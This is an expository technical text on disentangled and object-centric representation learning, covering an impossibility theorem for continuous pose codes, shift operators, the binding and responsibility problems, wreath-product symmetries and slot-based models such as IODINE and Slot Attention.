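The theorem states that no continuous encoder can disentangle a finite group acting on the space of all pictures into subspaces. Its proof relies on these conditions:

- The group is finite, such as ten rotations in steps of 36 degrees.
- The pictures include every possible setting of the pixels.
- The pose part is equivariant.
- The pose part holds no information about shape, so any picture's pose part can be turned into any other's by a transformation in the group.
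- The shape part is constant within each orbit and different for different orbits.
- The encoder and decoder are continuous, and the decoder recovers every picture exactly.

The proof starts with a picture that has no symmetry. The ten rotations produce ten versions of it, and the pose part must have a different value for each, or the decoder could not produce different outputs for them. Because the pose part holds no information about shape, every other picture has one of the same ten values. But any picture can be gradually faded into any other, and a continuous code cannot jump between separate values during the fade. All pictures would then have the same pose part, which contradicts the ten different values.

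The ban on shape information goes beyond the symmetry definition. Higgins and colleagues require only that each subgroup change its own part of the code, so the position part can also describe shape unless another subgroup changes the shape. For example, a picture of three pixels with brightnesses *a*, *b* and *c* can be encoded as the total brightness *a* + *b* + *c* and a point in a plane, found by adding arrows of lengths *a*, *b* and *c* drawn from the centre at 0, 120 and 240 degrees. Each shift turns the point by 120 degrees and leaves the total unchanged. This code is continuous and linear, determines the picture completely, and meets the symmetry definition for the group of shifts. Uniform pictures lie at the centre of the plane, where turning has no effect. However, the point's distance from the centre depends on the picture's contrast, so the position part also describes shape.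 The theorem rules out a complete separation of shape from pose, but not every code with a subspace for pose.

### Whether real pictures escape

Real pictures don't fill the space of all pictures, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply to them. But its proof works for any connected family of pictures that contains the transformed versions of its members, provided that at least one member has no symmetry. *Reducing Symmetry Increase in Equivariant Neural Networks* (2026) models data with symmetries as a finite number of connected pieces, each closed under the transformations. If that model is right, the theorem's conclusion also holds for real data.

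A collection of pictures can avoid this failure if the transformations move its pictures between parts of the collection that no gradual change connects. The 25 pictures of the ring world avoid it because they are isolated points. Handwritten 4s in ten orientations probably avoid it too, since small changes in handwriting rarely turn an upright 4 into one tilted by 36 degrees.

Excluding symmetric pictures is not enough to make a continuous encoder possible. Marchetti, Tegnér and colleagues (2022), in *Equivariant Representation Learning via Class-Pose Decomposition*, proved that data split exactly into a shape class and a pose if every move except the do-nothing move changes every data point. Their result doesn't address continuity. The non-uniform three-pixel pictures satisfy its assumption, but the position part still jumps during the fade.

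Dym, Lawrence and Siegel (2024), in *Equivariant Frames and the Impossibility of Continuous Canonicalization*, studied rules that bring every input into a standard pose. An exact pose code would supply such a rule, because one could undo the recorded pose. For finite groups, they showed that no such rule is continuous if the inputs without symmetry form a connected set. They also covered continuous rotations, which the 2021 theorem leaves out, and showed that no continuous rule exists for two or more points in a plane that rotate about a centre. For example, one could rotate the points until the first lies directly to the right of the centre, but no rotation can do this when the first point is at the centre.

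Symmetric objects are also common in some settings. In *Towards Symmetry-sensitive Pose Estimation*, Kriegler, Beleznai and Gelautz (2026) counted 27 symmetric objects among the 30 in T-LESS and 18 among the 28 in ITODD, two collections of textureless objects used to test pose estimation. Markings can remove the ambiguity. All 28 objects in another collection, HOPE, have symmetric shapes, but their distinctive textures resolve every symmetry.

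Researchers in pose estimation had run into the same jump before 2021. A rectangular object seen from above looks the same after a half turn, so one can label every view with an angle between −90 and 90 degrees. But views at 89 and −89 degrees then look almost alike and have very different labels, as Pitteri, Ramamonjisoa and colleagues pointed out in *On Object Symmetries and 6D Pose Estimation from Images* (2019). They trained two networks, each for a range of angles without a jump, and a classifier to choose between them.

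Kriegler and colleagues change the code to suit the object instead. For the rectangle, the cosine and sine of twice the angle change continuously and return to their starting values after a half turn. Their method extends this idea to several axes and higher degrees of symmetry. But the pose code then has a different meaning for each kind of shape, so it no longer separates pose from shape.

The encoder can also output a set of poses, such as three angles for the triangle. Pérez Rey, Marchetti and colleagues (2023), in *Equivariant Representation Learning in the Presence of Stabilizers*, found that this improved codes for pictures of rotating arrows and solids. A tiny bump on the triangle still reduces the correct set from three angles to one, so the discontinuity remains. Dym and colleagues avoid this jump by giving each pose a weight, so that weight can shift gradually from one pose to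 another.

Their experiment also suggests how much a discontinuity may reduce accuracy in practice. They turned handwritten digits into sets of 100 points in random order and trained networks to classify them. Sorting the points by one coordinate, which is discontinuous, gave 85.6 per cent accuracy. Continuous weighting gave up to 88.7 per cent when averaged over 25 sampled orders, but only about 75 per cent with one order. Reordering points is a different transformation from turning a shape, so the loss may be larger or smaller for turned shapes.

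Even when a continuous code exists, training may not find it. In *Topological Obstructions and How to Avoid Them*, Esmaeili, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) trained a variational autoencoder to encode images of one L-shaped object, rotating in the plane, as points on a circle. The object has no rotational symmetry, so the correct code is continuous. In two of the three runs they show, the encoder placed the angles along a figure of eight, which becomes a discontinuous code on the circle. They proved that training that changed the network smoothly could not undo this pattern without giving different angles the same code. Real training changes the network in small jumps and sometimes escapes the pattern, but slowly.

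### The experiments of 2021

Bouchacourt and colleagues first tested an ordinary variational autoencoder, β-VAE and CCI-VAE, which all learn without labels, on MNIST handwritten digits in ten evenly spaced orientations. When the models were trained only on 4s, changing one number in the code mostly turned the digit. When they were trained on all ten digits, no single number did this. Turning a digit changed many numbers at once, and the changes did not lie in a low-dimensional subspace, so the models had not simply stored rotation along a direction that combines several numbers. Shifts gave similar results. The team picked the models with the lowest loss on held-out pictures, so they may have passed over models with better-separated codes.

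The next test removed the difficulty of learning without labels by giving an autoencoder a digit, a rotated version of it, and the angle between them. To produce the rotated digit, the model encoded the original, rotated the first two numbers of the code by the known angle, left the other numbers unchanged, and decoded the result. This worked for some digits but not others. On a set of 2,000 simple shapes, each made of five random points joined by straight lines, the model often replaced the input with a stereotyped shape.

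A straight bar shows why this model cannot handle every shape. The bar looks the same after five of the ten steps, which make a half turn, so its two pose numbers must also be the same after a half turn. Only the centre of the plane stays in place under a half turn. But a single step doesn't move the centre either, so the model cannot draw the bar turned by 36 degrees. A handwritten 0, 1 or 8 has nearly the same symmetry. The five-point shapes rarely have such symmetries, so the model's failure on them may be due more to the limits of the network and its training. Bouchacourt and colleagues concede that a larger model trained for longer on more shapes might do better.

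### Operators on the whole code

Their alternative definition lets every transformation change the whole code. The group must factor into subgroups that share only the do-nothing transformation, and every transformation must be a product of one from each subgroup. For each subgroup, the model has an operator, which is a rule for changing codes, and the encoder must be equivariant. The subgroups need not commute, so the definition also covers combinations of turns and shifts, where the order matters.

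The main example is the **shift operator**. If a transformation returns to the start after *K* steps, the code consists of blocks of *K* numbers. Each step shifts every block by one place with wrap-around, like the five-number list for positions on the ring. The black picture causes no trouble, because its code can use blocks of equal numbers, which the shift leaves unchanged.

This operator works for a whole family of transformations because of a result about finite groups. Two matrix representations differ only by a change of axes if, for every move, their matrices have the same trace (the sum of the diagonal entries). A wrap-around shift of a picture with *N* pixels moves every pixel, so its matrix has trace 0, while the do-nothing move has trace *N*. The shift operator has the same traces if *K* divides *N*, so an invertible linear encoder can convert shifts of the picture into shifts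 of the code. This holds only approximately for rotations, because they leave the centre of the picture in place.

The table gives the mean squared error on test pictures. In the last column, the model had to estimate the transformation between the two pictures itself.

| Pictures | Two rotating numbers | Shift operator | Shift operator, transformation unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes, 10 rotations | 0.0208 | 0.0002 | 0.0010 |
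| Shapes, 10 horizontal shifts | 0.0352 | 0.0052 | 0.0097 |
| Digits, 10 rotations | 0.0660 | 0.0004 | 0.0035 |
| Digits, 10 horizontal shifts | 0.0838 | 0.0079 | not tested |

A model with several shift operators, separated by linear layers, also handled rotations combined with shifts in both directions, with errors of 0.002 to 0.005. An operator that rotates only two numbers of the code inevitably failed with a linear encoder too, because turning a picture changes almost every number in an invertible linear code.

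### A check with raw pixels

The new definition is easy to satisfy, as an example not in the 2021 paper shows. If the encoder returns the picture unchanged and the operators shift and turn its pixels, then transforming the picture before encoding it gives the same result as encoding it and then applying the operator. Each operator also corresponds to one subgroup. Raw pixels are therefore disentangled under this definition, even linearly, because shifting pixels is a matrix multiplication.

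In the ring world, the code (*p* + *c*, *p* − *c*) modulo 5 also passes. So does any encoder that gives different pictures different codes, even random ones, because the split was the only condition of the symmetry definition that such an encoder could fail. A constant code still passes.

Equivariance still excludes encoders that merge pictures inconsistently. Otherwise, the definition mainly constrains the model, which must have a separate operator for each kind of change. These operators are useful for predicting or undoing a change, but they don't let anyone read colour or pose from a particular part of the code. Requiring the operators to be matrices would exclude most random codes, but not raw pixels.

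Bouchacourt and colleagues mention work that learns operators directly on pixels, and they give two purposes for an encoder: rearranging information so that simple operators can act on it, and removing information that a later task doesn't need. The symmetry definition requires neither. An encoder adds little for shifts of flat pictures, because shifts are already linear on pixels and an invertible linear encoder outputs as many numbers as there are pixels. It is more useful for changes that no matrix can make to pixels, such as turning a solid object in depth.

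### A later test of operators

In *Latent Equivariant Operators for Robust Object Recognition*, Dinh and Deny (2026) tested whether operators help a classifier recognize objects in poses it has not seen. They placed digits on random checkerboards and trained on rotations of up to 72 degrees in either direction, or shifts of up to 4 pixels. A linear layer encoded each picture as 70 numbers, and a shift operator returned the code to a standard pose before classification. The pose was unknown at test time, so the model tried every operator and chose one by comparing the results with stored examples.

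The network's accuracy stayed nearly flat across the full range of rotations and shifts, but without an operator it fell sharply outside the training range. The operator also worked when the model had to learn it, and it handled most combinations of horizontal and vertical shifts that were absent from training. This method avoids the obstacle to a continuous pose code because choosing the best of several operators is a discrete search. Dinh and Deny note that nobody has yet shown that such methods scale to large, complex collections in unfamiliar poses.

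### Hidden sides and irreversible changes

Turning a solid object in depth can hide part of it. Suppose two cups, one chipped and one intact, look identical from behind. Turning them back produces different pictures, so no operator that receives only the rear view can predict both. Bouchacourt and colleagues therefore exclude such turns, which are not invertible as changes to pictures. Under the symmetry definition, the turns still form a group acting on the states of the world, but an encoder that receives only one picture gives both cups the same code from behind, so it cannot be equivariant. Either definition can apply only if the input contains the missing information, for example in several views.

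Irreversible events, such as breaking a cup, fit neither definition, even for an observer who sees everything, because both definitions start from a group. The equivariance equation still makes sense for such events, so Dean and colleagues could build their wider definition on it.

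## What changes when a scene holds several objects

So far, every scene on the ring has held one object. We now add a second, and each object has one of five positions and one of five colours. If both are at the same position, we assume the picture shows them side by side, with their colours in a fixed order, so neither hides the other.

### Which colour belongs to which position

Suppose one picture shows a red object at position 0 and a blue one at position 2, and another shows blue at 0 and red at 2. A code that lists the positions in one part and the colours in another is ({0, 2}, {red, blue}) for both pictures. This is the binding problem in its simplest form. *Binding via Reconstruction Clustering* (Greff, Srivastava and Schmidhuber, 2015) illustrates it with four units, which stand for "square", "triangle", "top" and "bottom". A single shape switches on two units, but a square above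 a triangle and a triangle above a square both switch on all four.

Separating the attributes better does not help. The two-circle code of the ring world is linearly disentangled for one object. If a network's units respond to both objects at once, and the responses add up, the code of a scene is the sum of the codes of its objects. Both pictures then have the code (0.19, 0.59, 0.19, −0.59). The sum cannot depend on the pairing, because every number in it comes from position alone or from colour alone. The code made of the four products cos *P* cos *C*, cos *P* sin *C* and so on is entangled under the linear definition, but it distinguishes the two pictures. Its first number adds up to 1.65 for one and −1.62 for the other. A sum of object codes can preserve the pairing only if some of its numbers depend on both attributes.

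In their 2020 survey, Greff and colleagues call this collision the superposition catastrophe, von der Malsburg's name for it, and trace the problem to Rosenblatt in 1961. They also describe a remedy that Smolensky introduced in 1990, the tensor product representation. For each object, it multiplies every number in one description by every number in another, then adds up the results over the objects. For the ring, this can be a table with five rows for the positions and five columns for the colours, where each object adds 1 to the cell for its position and colour. The two lists of attributes contain only the table's row and column totals, which are the same for both pictures.

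The drawback of the table is its size. It has 25 cells where the lists need ten units, and a third attribute with five values would make that 125 against 15. The 2015 paper makes the same objection to having one unit per combination, and adds that separate units generalise better. A unit for "top" also works for a circle that the system has never seen, but a unit for "square at the top" does not. The paper attributes the neglect of binding in machine learning partly to test data, since most image collections showed one object and most speech recordings had one speaker. Convolutional networks also hide the problem, because they run the same detectors at every place in the picture, which keeps the features of well-separated objects from interfering. But the network has to compute each feature many times, and it does not separate a pattern from its location.

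### Two objects with names

Binding is easy if the objects have names. Suppose one is always a disc, *D*, and the other is always a square, *S*. Four values then describe a scene (*p*<sub>*D*</sub>, *c*<sub>*D*</sub>, *p*<sub>*S*</sub> and *c*<sub>*S*</sub>), and the group of moves is the direct product *C*<sub>5</sub> × *C*<sub>5</sub> × *C*<sub>5</sub> × *C*<sub>5</sub>, which has 625 members.

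We can split these four factors by object, with the disc's position and colour in one subgroup and the square's in the other, or by attribute, with both positions in one subgroup and both colours in the other. The symmetry definition accepts either split because it works for any direct product. In the table, all sums and differences are modulo 5, and each part contains two of the stored numbers.

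| Code | Disentangled by object | Disentangled by attribute |
|---|---|---|
| (*p*<sub>*D*</sub>, *c*<sub>*D*</sub>, *p*<sub>*S*</sub>, *c*<sub>*S*</sub>) | yes | yes |
| (*p*<sub>*D*</sub> + *c*<sub>*D*</sub>, *p*<sub>*D*</sub> − *c*<sub>*D*</sub>, *p*<sub>*S*</sub> + *c*<sub>*S*</sub>, *p*<sub>*S*</sub> − *c*<sub>*S*</sub>) | yes | no |
| (*p*<sub>*D*</sub> + *p*<sub>*S*</sub>, *p*<sub>*D*</sub> − *p*<sub>*S*</sub>, *c*<sub>*D*</sub> + *c*<sub>*S*</sub>, *c*<sub>*D*</sub> − *c*<sub>*S*</sub>) | no | yes |

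So for named objects the two targets are the same kind of requirement, and one code can meet both. Which target to use depends on the task. Higgins and colleagues note, for example, that finding a forest does not require representing each tree.

Naming every object, however, makes the representation grow with the number of possible objects. *Toward Compositional Generalization in Object-Oriented World Modeling* (Zhao, Kong and colleagues, 2022) studies scenes that hold a few objects from a larger library. One of its scene descriptions gives every object in the library a permanent part, which takes a special null value when the object is absent. A game with four cars, two of them on the board at a time, needs four parts. A library of a thousand objects would need a thousand parts, nearly all null in any one scene, and two copies of the same object would still share one part.

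### Two interchangeable objects

Now make both objects discs. There are still 25 × 25 = 625 ordered descriptions, each giving the state of disc 1 and then that of disc 2, but exchanging the two states changes nothing in the picture. In 25 of the descriptions the discs have the same position and colour, so the exchange changes nothing in the description either. The other 600 fall into 300 pairs, which makes 325 different pictures. (The separate lists of positions and colours take only 15 × 15 = 225 values, so 100 of those values stand for two pictures each.)

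The derivation that follows does not come from the literature. It applies the definition that Higgins and colleagues proposed directly to the two discs.

Suppose both discs are red, and (0, 1) means that disc 1 is at position 0 and disc 2 is at position 1. The description (1, 0) gives the same picture, so an encoder must give both the same code. Moving disc 1 one step right changes (0, 1) to (1, 1), with both discs at position 1, and changes (1, 0) to (2, 0), with the discs at positions 2 and 0. If the encoder gives these two different pictures different codes, no action on codes can match the move, because it would have to send one code to two different codes.

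The same happens with every move that shifts the two discs differently. Suppose a move shifts disc 1 by *g*<sub>1</sub> and disc 2 by *g*<sub>2</sub>, where each shift is a change of position and colour, and the discs start in different states *s*<sub>1</sub> and *s*<sub>2</sub>. They end in *s*<sub>1</sub> + *g*<sub>1</sub> and *s*<sub>2</sub> + *g*<sub>2</sub>. From the exchanged description, they end in *s*<sub>2</sub> + *g*<sub>1</sub> and *s*<sub>1</sub> + *g*<sub>2</sub>. The two results contain the same states only if *g*<sub>1</sub> = *g*<sub>2</sub>, so only the 25 of the 625 moves that shift both discs alike carry over to the codes.

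When one object hides another, moving to get a better view can resolve the ambiguity, but no viewpoint shows which disc is number 1. A film might, if the observer follows the discs from the start. Greff and colleagues argue similarly in the 2020 survey that an object's code needs a memory of its past, because an object can change its visible properties and remain the same object. Their example is the prince who turns into a frog.

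An encoder can still follow all 625 moves if it discards most of the information. Since (0, 1) and (1, 0) share a code, equivariance forces (1, 1) and (2, 0) to share one, then (2, 1) and (3, 0), and so on. So moving one disc forward and the other back by the same amount never changes the code. The code can hold at most the sum of the positions and the sum of the colours, both modulo 5. That gives 25 values for 325 pictures, or 13 pictures per value.

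The code made of the two sums satisfies all three conditions of the definition when the moves are grouped by attribute, because position moves change only the sum of positions and colour moves change only the sum of colours. If the moves are grouped by object instead, a code computed from these sums satisfies the conditions only if it is constant, because the part for disc 1 must ignore the moves of disc 2, and those moves alone can turn any value of the two sums into any other.

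### Moves and swaps together

To describe a code with one part per disc, we need a group that includes the swap of the two discs. *Revisiting Multi-Permutation Equivariance through the Lens of Irreducible Representations* (Sverdlov, Springer and Dym, 2024) studies groups of this kind, called **wreath products**. Each member of a wreath product applies a separately chosen member of a group *G* to each of *k* objects, then reorders the objects. The wreath product has |*G*|<sup>*k*</sup> × *k*! members, where |*G*| is the number of members of *G*. That is 25² × 2 = 1,250 for two discs and 93,750 for three.

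The result of a swap and a move depends on their order. From the list of positions (0, 2), moving the first disc one step and then swapping gives (2, 1), but swapping and then moving the first disc gives (3, 0). Swapping, moving the first disc and swapping back moves the second disc. So the first disc's moves don't even form a normal subgroup, which is the weaker condition some researchers have proposed in place of a direct product.

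The group of 1,250 splits into a direct product, but not by object or by attribute. One factor contains the 25 moves that shift both discs alike. The other contains the 25 opposite moves, which shift the first disc forward and the second back by the same amount, each with or without a swap. As with joint and opposite steps of position and colour, one step right for the first disc alone equals three joint steps right plus three opposite steps, in which the first disc moves right and the second left. A split by object fails because the swap turns one disc's moves into the other's. A split by attribute fails because a single swap exchanges the positions and the colours together. Allowing a separate swap for each attribute would merge "red at 0, blue at 2" with "blue at 0, red at 2", which is the binding error again.

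A code that respects the wreath product encodes each disc with the same map *f*, so the list of states (*s*<sub>1</sub>, *s*<sub>2</sub>) becomes the list (*f*(*s*<sub>1</sub>), *f*(*s*<sub>2</sub>)). Swapping the discs swaps the parts, and moving one disc changes one part. Since the picture doesn't show the order of the discs, its code is the unordered pair {*f*(*s*<sub>1</sub>), *f*(*s*<sub>2</sub>)}. If two red discs are at 0 and 1, "move one of the discs a step" can produce either {1, 1} or {0, 2}, and the code also has two possible results, one for each picture. Equivariance therefore still holds, but as a relation between sets of possible results.

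### Object identity and the responsibility problem

Mansouri, Hartford and colleagues (2023), in *Object-Centric Architectures Enable Efficient Causal Representation Learning*, showed what interchangeable objects do to attempts to recover attributes from data. Their first proposition is that the generator, the process that turns a list of properties into a picture, is not injective if the order of the objects in the list makes no difference to the picture. The proof exhibits two lists in different orders that give one picture. (It needs a scene in which the objects differ in some property, since otherwise reordering leaves the list as it was.)

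Mansouri and colleagues found that nearly all the identifiability theorems they surveyed assume an injective generator. The 2026 theorem of Simon and colleagues on orthogonal effects also requires an invertible decoder, so it doesn't cover two interchangeable balls. Always listing the leftmost ball first doesn't fix this, because the theorem also requires the codes to fill a box. With that ordering, the first horizontal position is never larger than the second, so the possible pairs fill only a triangle.

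Methods that learn from pairs of pictures face a second difficulty. In the method that Ahuja and colleagues published in 2022, which Mansouri and colleagues build on, one property of one object changes between the two pictures, and training makes one place in the code change by a matching amount. This works only if each place in the code refers to the same object in both pictures. If the objects are interchangeable, the encoder may list them in a different order for the second picture, and the method then compares one object with another.

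The second proposition is that the order has to change somewhere. Suppose two red discs start at opposite points on the ring, and both slide smoothly, rather than in steps, half a circle in the same direction. The final picture is identical to the first, so the code is the same too, and its first part describes the disc at the top both times. But the disc that started at the top is now at the bottom. If the first part had followed that disc smoothly, it would now describe the bottom. So at some angle the two parts must switch discs, and the code jumps.

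Zhang, Hare and Prügel-Bennett (2019), in *FSPool*, called this the responsibility problem because it concerns which output of a network is responsible for which object. Their example is a square made of four points, which looks the same after a quarter turn. They found that standard autoencoders could not reconstruct even such simple rotating polygons with near-zero error. The problem does not arise when the objects' properties come from a finite list, as in the original ring world, because the properties then do not change gradually.

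Hayes, Saitis and Fazekas (2023) proved in general, in *The Responsibility Problem in Neural Networks with Unordered Targets*, that if each object has at least two continuous properties, any rule that arranges a set of objects into a list is discontinuous at uncountably many sets. With a single number per object, sorting from smallest to largest is continuous, because two numbers on a line cannot trade places without first being equal. With two numbers per object, two objects can trade places without ever being equal. For example, if we sort balls from left to right and a ball near the floor passes beneath one near the ceiling, the two heights in the list swap at the moment they pass.

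The obstruction resembles the one for a single symmetric shape, but an unordered pair of parts avoids it, because the pair changes smoothly throughout. A fixed list of numbers can also be continuous and complete if it has no separate part for each object. For example, if two points in a plane are written as complex numbers *u* and *v*, the pair (*u* + *v*, *uv*) changes continuously and determines the two points, but each number in the pair depends on both points.

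Zhang and colleagues' own method avoids the responsibility problem but runs into the binding problem. It sorts each feature separately across the objects, so no object has to keep a place in the list and the output doesn't jump. But the sorted columns no longer record which values belong to the same object. Points at (0, 0) and (1, 1) give the sorted columns 0, 1 and 0, 1, and so do points at (0, 1) and (1, 0). To limit this loss, they let a small network transform each object's features before the sorting. In this example, adding the sum of the two coordinates as a third feature would be enough to tell the pairs apart, since it is 0 and 2 for the first pair and 1 and 1 for the second. As with the sum of the discs' codes, the model has to mix each object's attributes before it pools the objects.

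### How much interchangeable objects cost

Mansouri and colleagues measured how much a non-injective generator hurts recovery, using Ahuja and colleagues' training method and a standard image network. The pictures showed two, three or four simple shapes. In one version, a property that the network did not have to recover, such as colour, always showed which object was first, second and so on, which made the generator injective. In the other version, that property was random. The score is the average correlation between each true property and the recovered number matched to it.

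| | 2 objects | 3 objects | 4 objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position, objects marked | 0.96 | 0.99 | 0.98 |
| Position, objects not marked | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.21 |
| Position, colour, size and rotation, objects marked | 0.91 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Position, colour, size and rotation, objects not marked | 0.58 | 0.42 | 0.27 |
| 1/*k* | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.25 |

They describe 1/*k*, for *k* objects, as an upper bound on the unmarked version's score. The bound holds for position, but all three scores for the larger set of properties are slightly above it, so 1/*k* is a rough summary of the experiments, not a theorem about correlation.

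A short calculation, which is not in their paper, gives a bound that does hold. Suppose the objects' properties are independent and the numbering is arbitrary. Given a picture, each object is equally likely to be number 1, so the best estimate of object 1's horizontal position is the average over all *k* objects. That average has 1/*k* of the variance of a single position. A code can therefore explain at most 1/*k* of the variance of any one object's property, and its correlation with that property is at most 1/√*k*, or 0.71, 0.58 and 0.50 for two, three and four objects. All the scores in the table for unmarked objects are below this bound. A code that read every object perfectly but numbered them at random would have a correlation of exactly 1/*k*, which may be why the measured scores are close to 1/*k*.

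The limit comes from numbering the objects, since a picture can show every object's position clearly without showing which object is number 1. Mansouri and colleagues therefore separate the objects first and match them between pictures before comparing their properties.

### Objects that interact

The wreath product assumes that every object can move independently of the others. Being able to describe such moves is enough for many purposes, but a model's predictions of what happens next carry over from one scene to another only if the laws of motion are the same in both.

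Suppose that a disc stepping onto an occupied position pushes the other disc one step ahead. From (0, 1), a step right by the first disc leads to (1, 2). From (0, 3), the same step leads to (1, 3), with no push. Shifting one disc alone can therefore change whether a push happens, whereas shifting both by the same amount shifts the outcome by that amount. The law of motion is still symmetric under shifting both discs together and under swapping them, but no longer under shifting each disc separately.

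*Exact equivariance, kept through training, buys zero-shot generalisation across the symmetry group* (Wang, 2026) makes this point about solid objects in space. If the objects don't interact, the symmetries include turning and shifting each object separately and relabelling the objects. Together these form the wreath product of the group of rigid motions with the group of relabellings. Once the way one object turns depends on the direction to another, the only symmetries left are rigid motions of the whole scene and relabellings.

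On the ring, the reduction can be partial. If the push ignores colour, repainting either disc still has no effect on the motion, and 5 × 25 × 2 = 250 of the 1,250 transformations survive. If only discs of the same colour push each other, 50 survive. Interaction can therefore make the objects dependent in one attribute and leave them independent in another. It also weakens the case for using an agent's actions as the symmetries of its world. A push changes both objects at once. Stepping back does not pull the other disc along, so these actions do not form a group.

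A smaller symmetry group leaves a network more freedom, which it needs to relate one object to another. Sverdlov and colleagues report that almost all linear layers that respect a wreath product are Siamese, meaning that they process each object separately with the same weights, if *G* can carry any entry of an object's description to any other. In the disc example, if 25 numbers describe each disc, with a 1 for its state and 0 elsewhere, a linear layer on the two lists has 2,500 weights. Equivariance under all 1,250 transformations leaves 26 free choices, of which 25 concern a disc's own list. The last multiplies the other disc's total, which is uninformative because it is always 1. Equivariance under only the 50 joint moves and swaps leaves 50 free choices, and 25 of them let the output for one disc depend on the other's position relative to it.

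Wang's experiments on simulated point clouds with two objects suggest the same. The models predicted the next state of a scene, and the table gives their median error over five training runs, relative to predicting no change. The last column shows how much the error grew when Wang rotated the whole scene to orientations absent from training.

| Model | Error on familiar orientations | Growth on new orientations |
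|---|---|---|
| Equivariant, with the objects' relative position | 0.30 | 1.00 times |
| Equivariant, each object by itself | 0.46 | 1.00 times |
| Ordinary network, with the objects' relative position | 0.07 | 11.7 times |

Wang proves that the equivariant models' growth of 1.00 follows from their design, so it is not evidence about learning. The first two rows show how much treating interacting objects separately hurts performance. The ordinary network was by far the most accurate on orientations like those in its training data, so respecting the remaining symmetry did not make the equivariant models accurate. Wang attributes part of their error to the type of equivariant network used, which cannot express the product of directions that this interaction involves.

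### Two targets

Separating attributes and separating objects are two ways of dividing up the same transformations when the objects are named and don't interact. When the objects are interchangeable, the two are different goals, and a different symmetry group fits each.

| | One part per attribute | One part per object |
|---|---|---|
| Order of the parts | Fixed | Arbitrary |
| Number of parts | The same for every scene | Varies with the scene |
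| Format of the parts | Different for each attribute | The same for every object |
| Group | Direct product | Wreath product |

Researchers can impose an order on objects only by using some attribute to determine it. The 2020 survey by Greff and colleagues describes codes that tie each part to a place in the picture, and codes that tie each part to a category of object. In the first kind, an object that moves may switch to a different part, which makes it hard to follow. In the second, the code cannot represent two objects of the same category. Both kinds entangle the separation of objects with an attribute, because that attribute determines which part represents an object. Greff and colleagues argue that the separation should not depend on what the objects are like, so that a model can also represent objects with new combinations of attributes.

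A varying number of objects is awkward to represent with a code of fixed length. With at most two discs on the ring, there are 1 + 25 + 325 = 351 possible pictures, and when a picture has only one disc, the second part of the code has no disc to describe. A model can mark that part as empty, but the length of the code still limits the number of objects.

The shared format makes objects comparable. If the parts encode colour in the same way, one rule can check whether any two objects have the same colour, and whatever a model learns about one object applies to the rest. Greff and colleagues point out that an ordinary network can avoid the binding problem by learning separate features for each object, but it then loses the common format. Wang tested this with objects that do not interact. When the objects were placed in new arrangements, the error of a single network that received the whole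 scene grew 4.7-fold, while the error of a network applied to each object separately, with the object's location subtracted, did not grow. The subtraction guarantees that result, but it also removes the relative positions needed when objects interact.

Researchers call the identical, unordered parts **slots**. Greff and colleagues note that if every slot has the same format and weights, and nothing else distinguishes them, they will all compute the same thing from the same picture. For the slots to describe different objects, what each one computes has to depend on what the others already describe.

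## Separating objects into slots

A plain variational autoencoder has a single code for the whole scene. Greff, Lopez Kaufman and colleagues (2019), in *Multi-Object Representation Learning with Iterative Variational Inference*, trained one on pictures of single objects and found that individual numbers in the code controlled recognisable attributes. When they trained the same network on scenes with several objects, changing one number altered several attributes of several objects. Their own model, IODINE, uses one slot per object instead. Because every slot has the same weights, the model needs some way to make the slots describe different objects.

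### A picture and a mask for each slot

IODINE describes a scene by *K* vectors, *z*<sub>1</sub> to *z*<sub>*K*</sub>, and a single decoder processes each vector separately. For slot *k*, the decoder outputs a full picture μ<sub>*k*</sub> and a score for every pixel. A softmax then turns the scores into masks. At each pixel, it raises *e* to each slot's score and divides each result by their total, so the masks sum to 1. With two slots, scores of 2 and 0 at a pixel give masks of 0.88 and 0.12. If the second score rises to 4, the first slot's mask falls to 0.12, although its score is still 2.

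The probability of a picture *x* is

*p*(*x*|*z*<sub>1</sub>, …, *z*<sub>*K*</sub>) = ∏<sub>*i*</sub> Σ<sub>*k*</sub> *m*<sub>*ik*</sub> N(*x*<sub>*i*</sub>; μ<sub>*ik*</sub>, σ²).

Here *m*<sub>*ik*</sub> is the mask of slot *k* at pixel *i*, and N(*x*<sub>*i*</sub>; μ<sub>*ik*</sub>, σ²) is the height at *x*<sub>*i*</sub> of a bell curve centred on the value that slot *k* predicts for the pixel. A pixel is probable if some slot with a large mask there predicts a value close to the true one. The formula sums over the slots, which share one decoder, so reordering them doesn't change the picture.

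Inferring the slot vectors is harder than decoding them into an image, because any slot could account for any pixel, and once one does, the others no longer need to. IODINE therefore works in rounds. In each round, it samples a random vector for each slot, decodes all the slots, and passes the errors and masks to a network that adjusts each slot's vector. Since the slots share all their weights, they first become different through the random sampling.

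### Slot Attention

Decoding in every round is slow. Locatello, Weissenborn and colleagues (2020), in *Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention*, moved the competition between slots into the encoder. An ordinary image network first converts the picture into *N* feature vectors *x*<sub>1</sub>, …, *x*<sub>*N*</sub>, one for each region. The model draws *K* starting slots *s*<sub>1</sub>, …, *s*<sub>*K*</sub> from one Gaussian distribution, whose mean and spread it learns, and repeats three steps:

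1. *M*<sub>*ij*</sub> = *k*(*x*<sub>*i*</sub>) · *q*(*s*<sub>*j*</sub>) / √*D* measures how well region *i* matches slot *j*.
2. *a*<sub>*ij*</sub> = exp(*M*<sub>*ij*</sub>) / Σ<sub>*l*</sub> exp(*M*<sub>*il*</sub>) divides region *i* among the slots.
3. *u*<sub>*j*</sub> = Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *a*<sub>*ij*</sub> *v*(*x*<sub>*i*</sub>) / Σ<sub>*i*</sub> *a*<sub>*ij*</sub> averages the regions that slot *j* has obtained.

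The maps *k*, *q* and *v* are learned matrices with outputs of length *D*. A small recurrent network, shared by all slots, then combines *u*<sub>*j*</sub> with the old *s*<sub>*j*</sub> to produce the new *s*<sub>*j*</sub>. Locatello and colleagues used three rounds in training.

The slots compete in the second step. The sum there runs over the slots, so one slot can take a larger share of a region only if the others take less. Most uses of attention sum over the regions instead, which would let every slot attend to the same object. The procedure resembles *k*-means clustering with slots as cluster centres, except that the similarity measure and the update rule are learned.

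Locatello and colleagues proved that reordering the starting slots reorders the final slots in the same way and changes nothing else. Two slots that started out equal would therefore stay equal, which is why the random starts matter. Random starts also allow a model trained with seven slots to run with eleven. For the two interchangeable discs, the design builds in the symmetry under swapping, but whether moving one disc changes only one slot depends on training.

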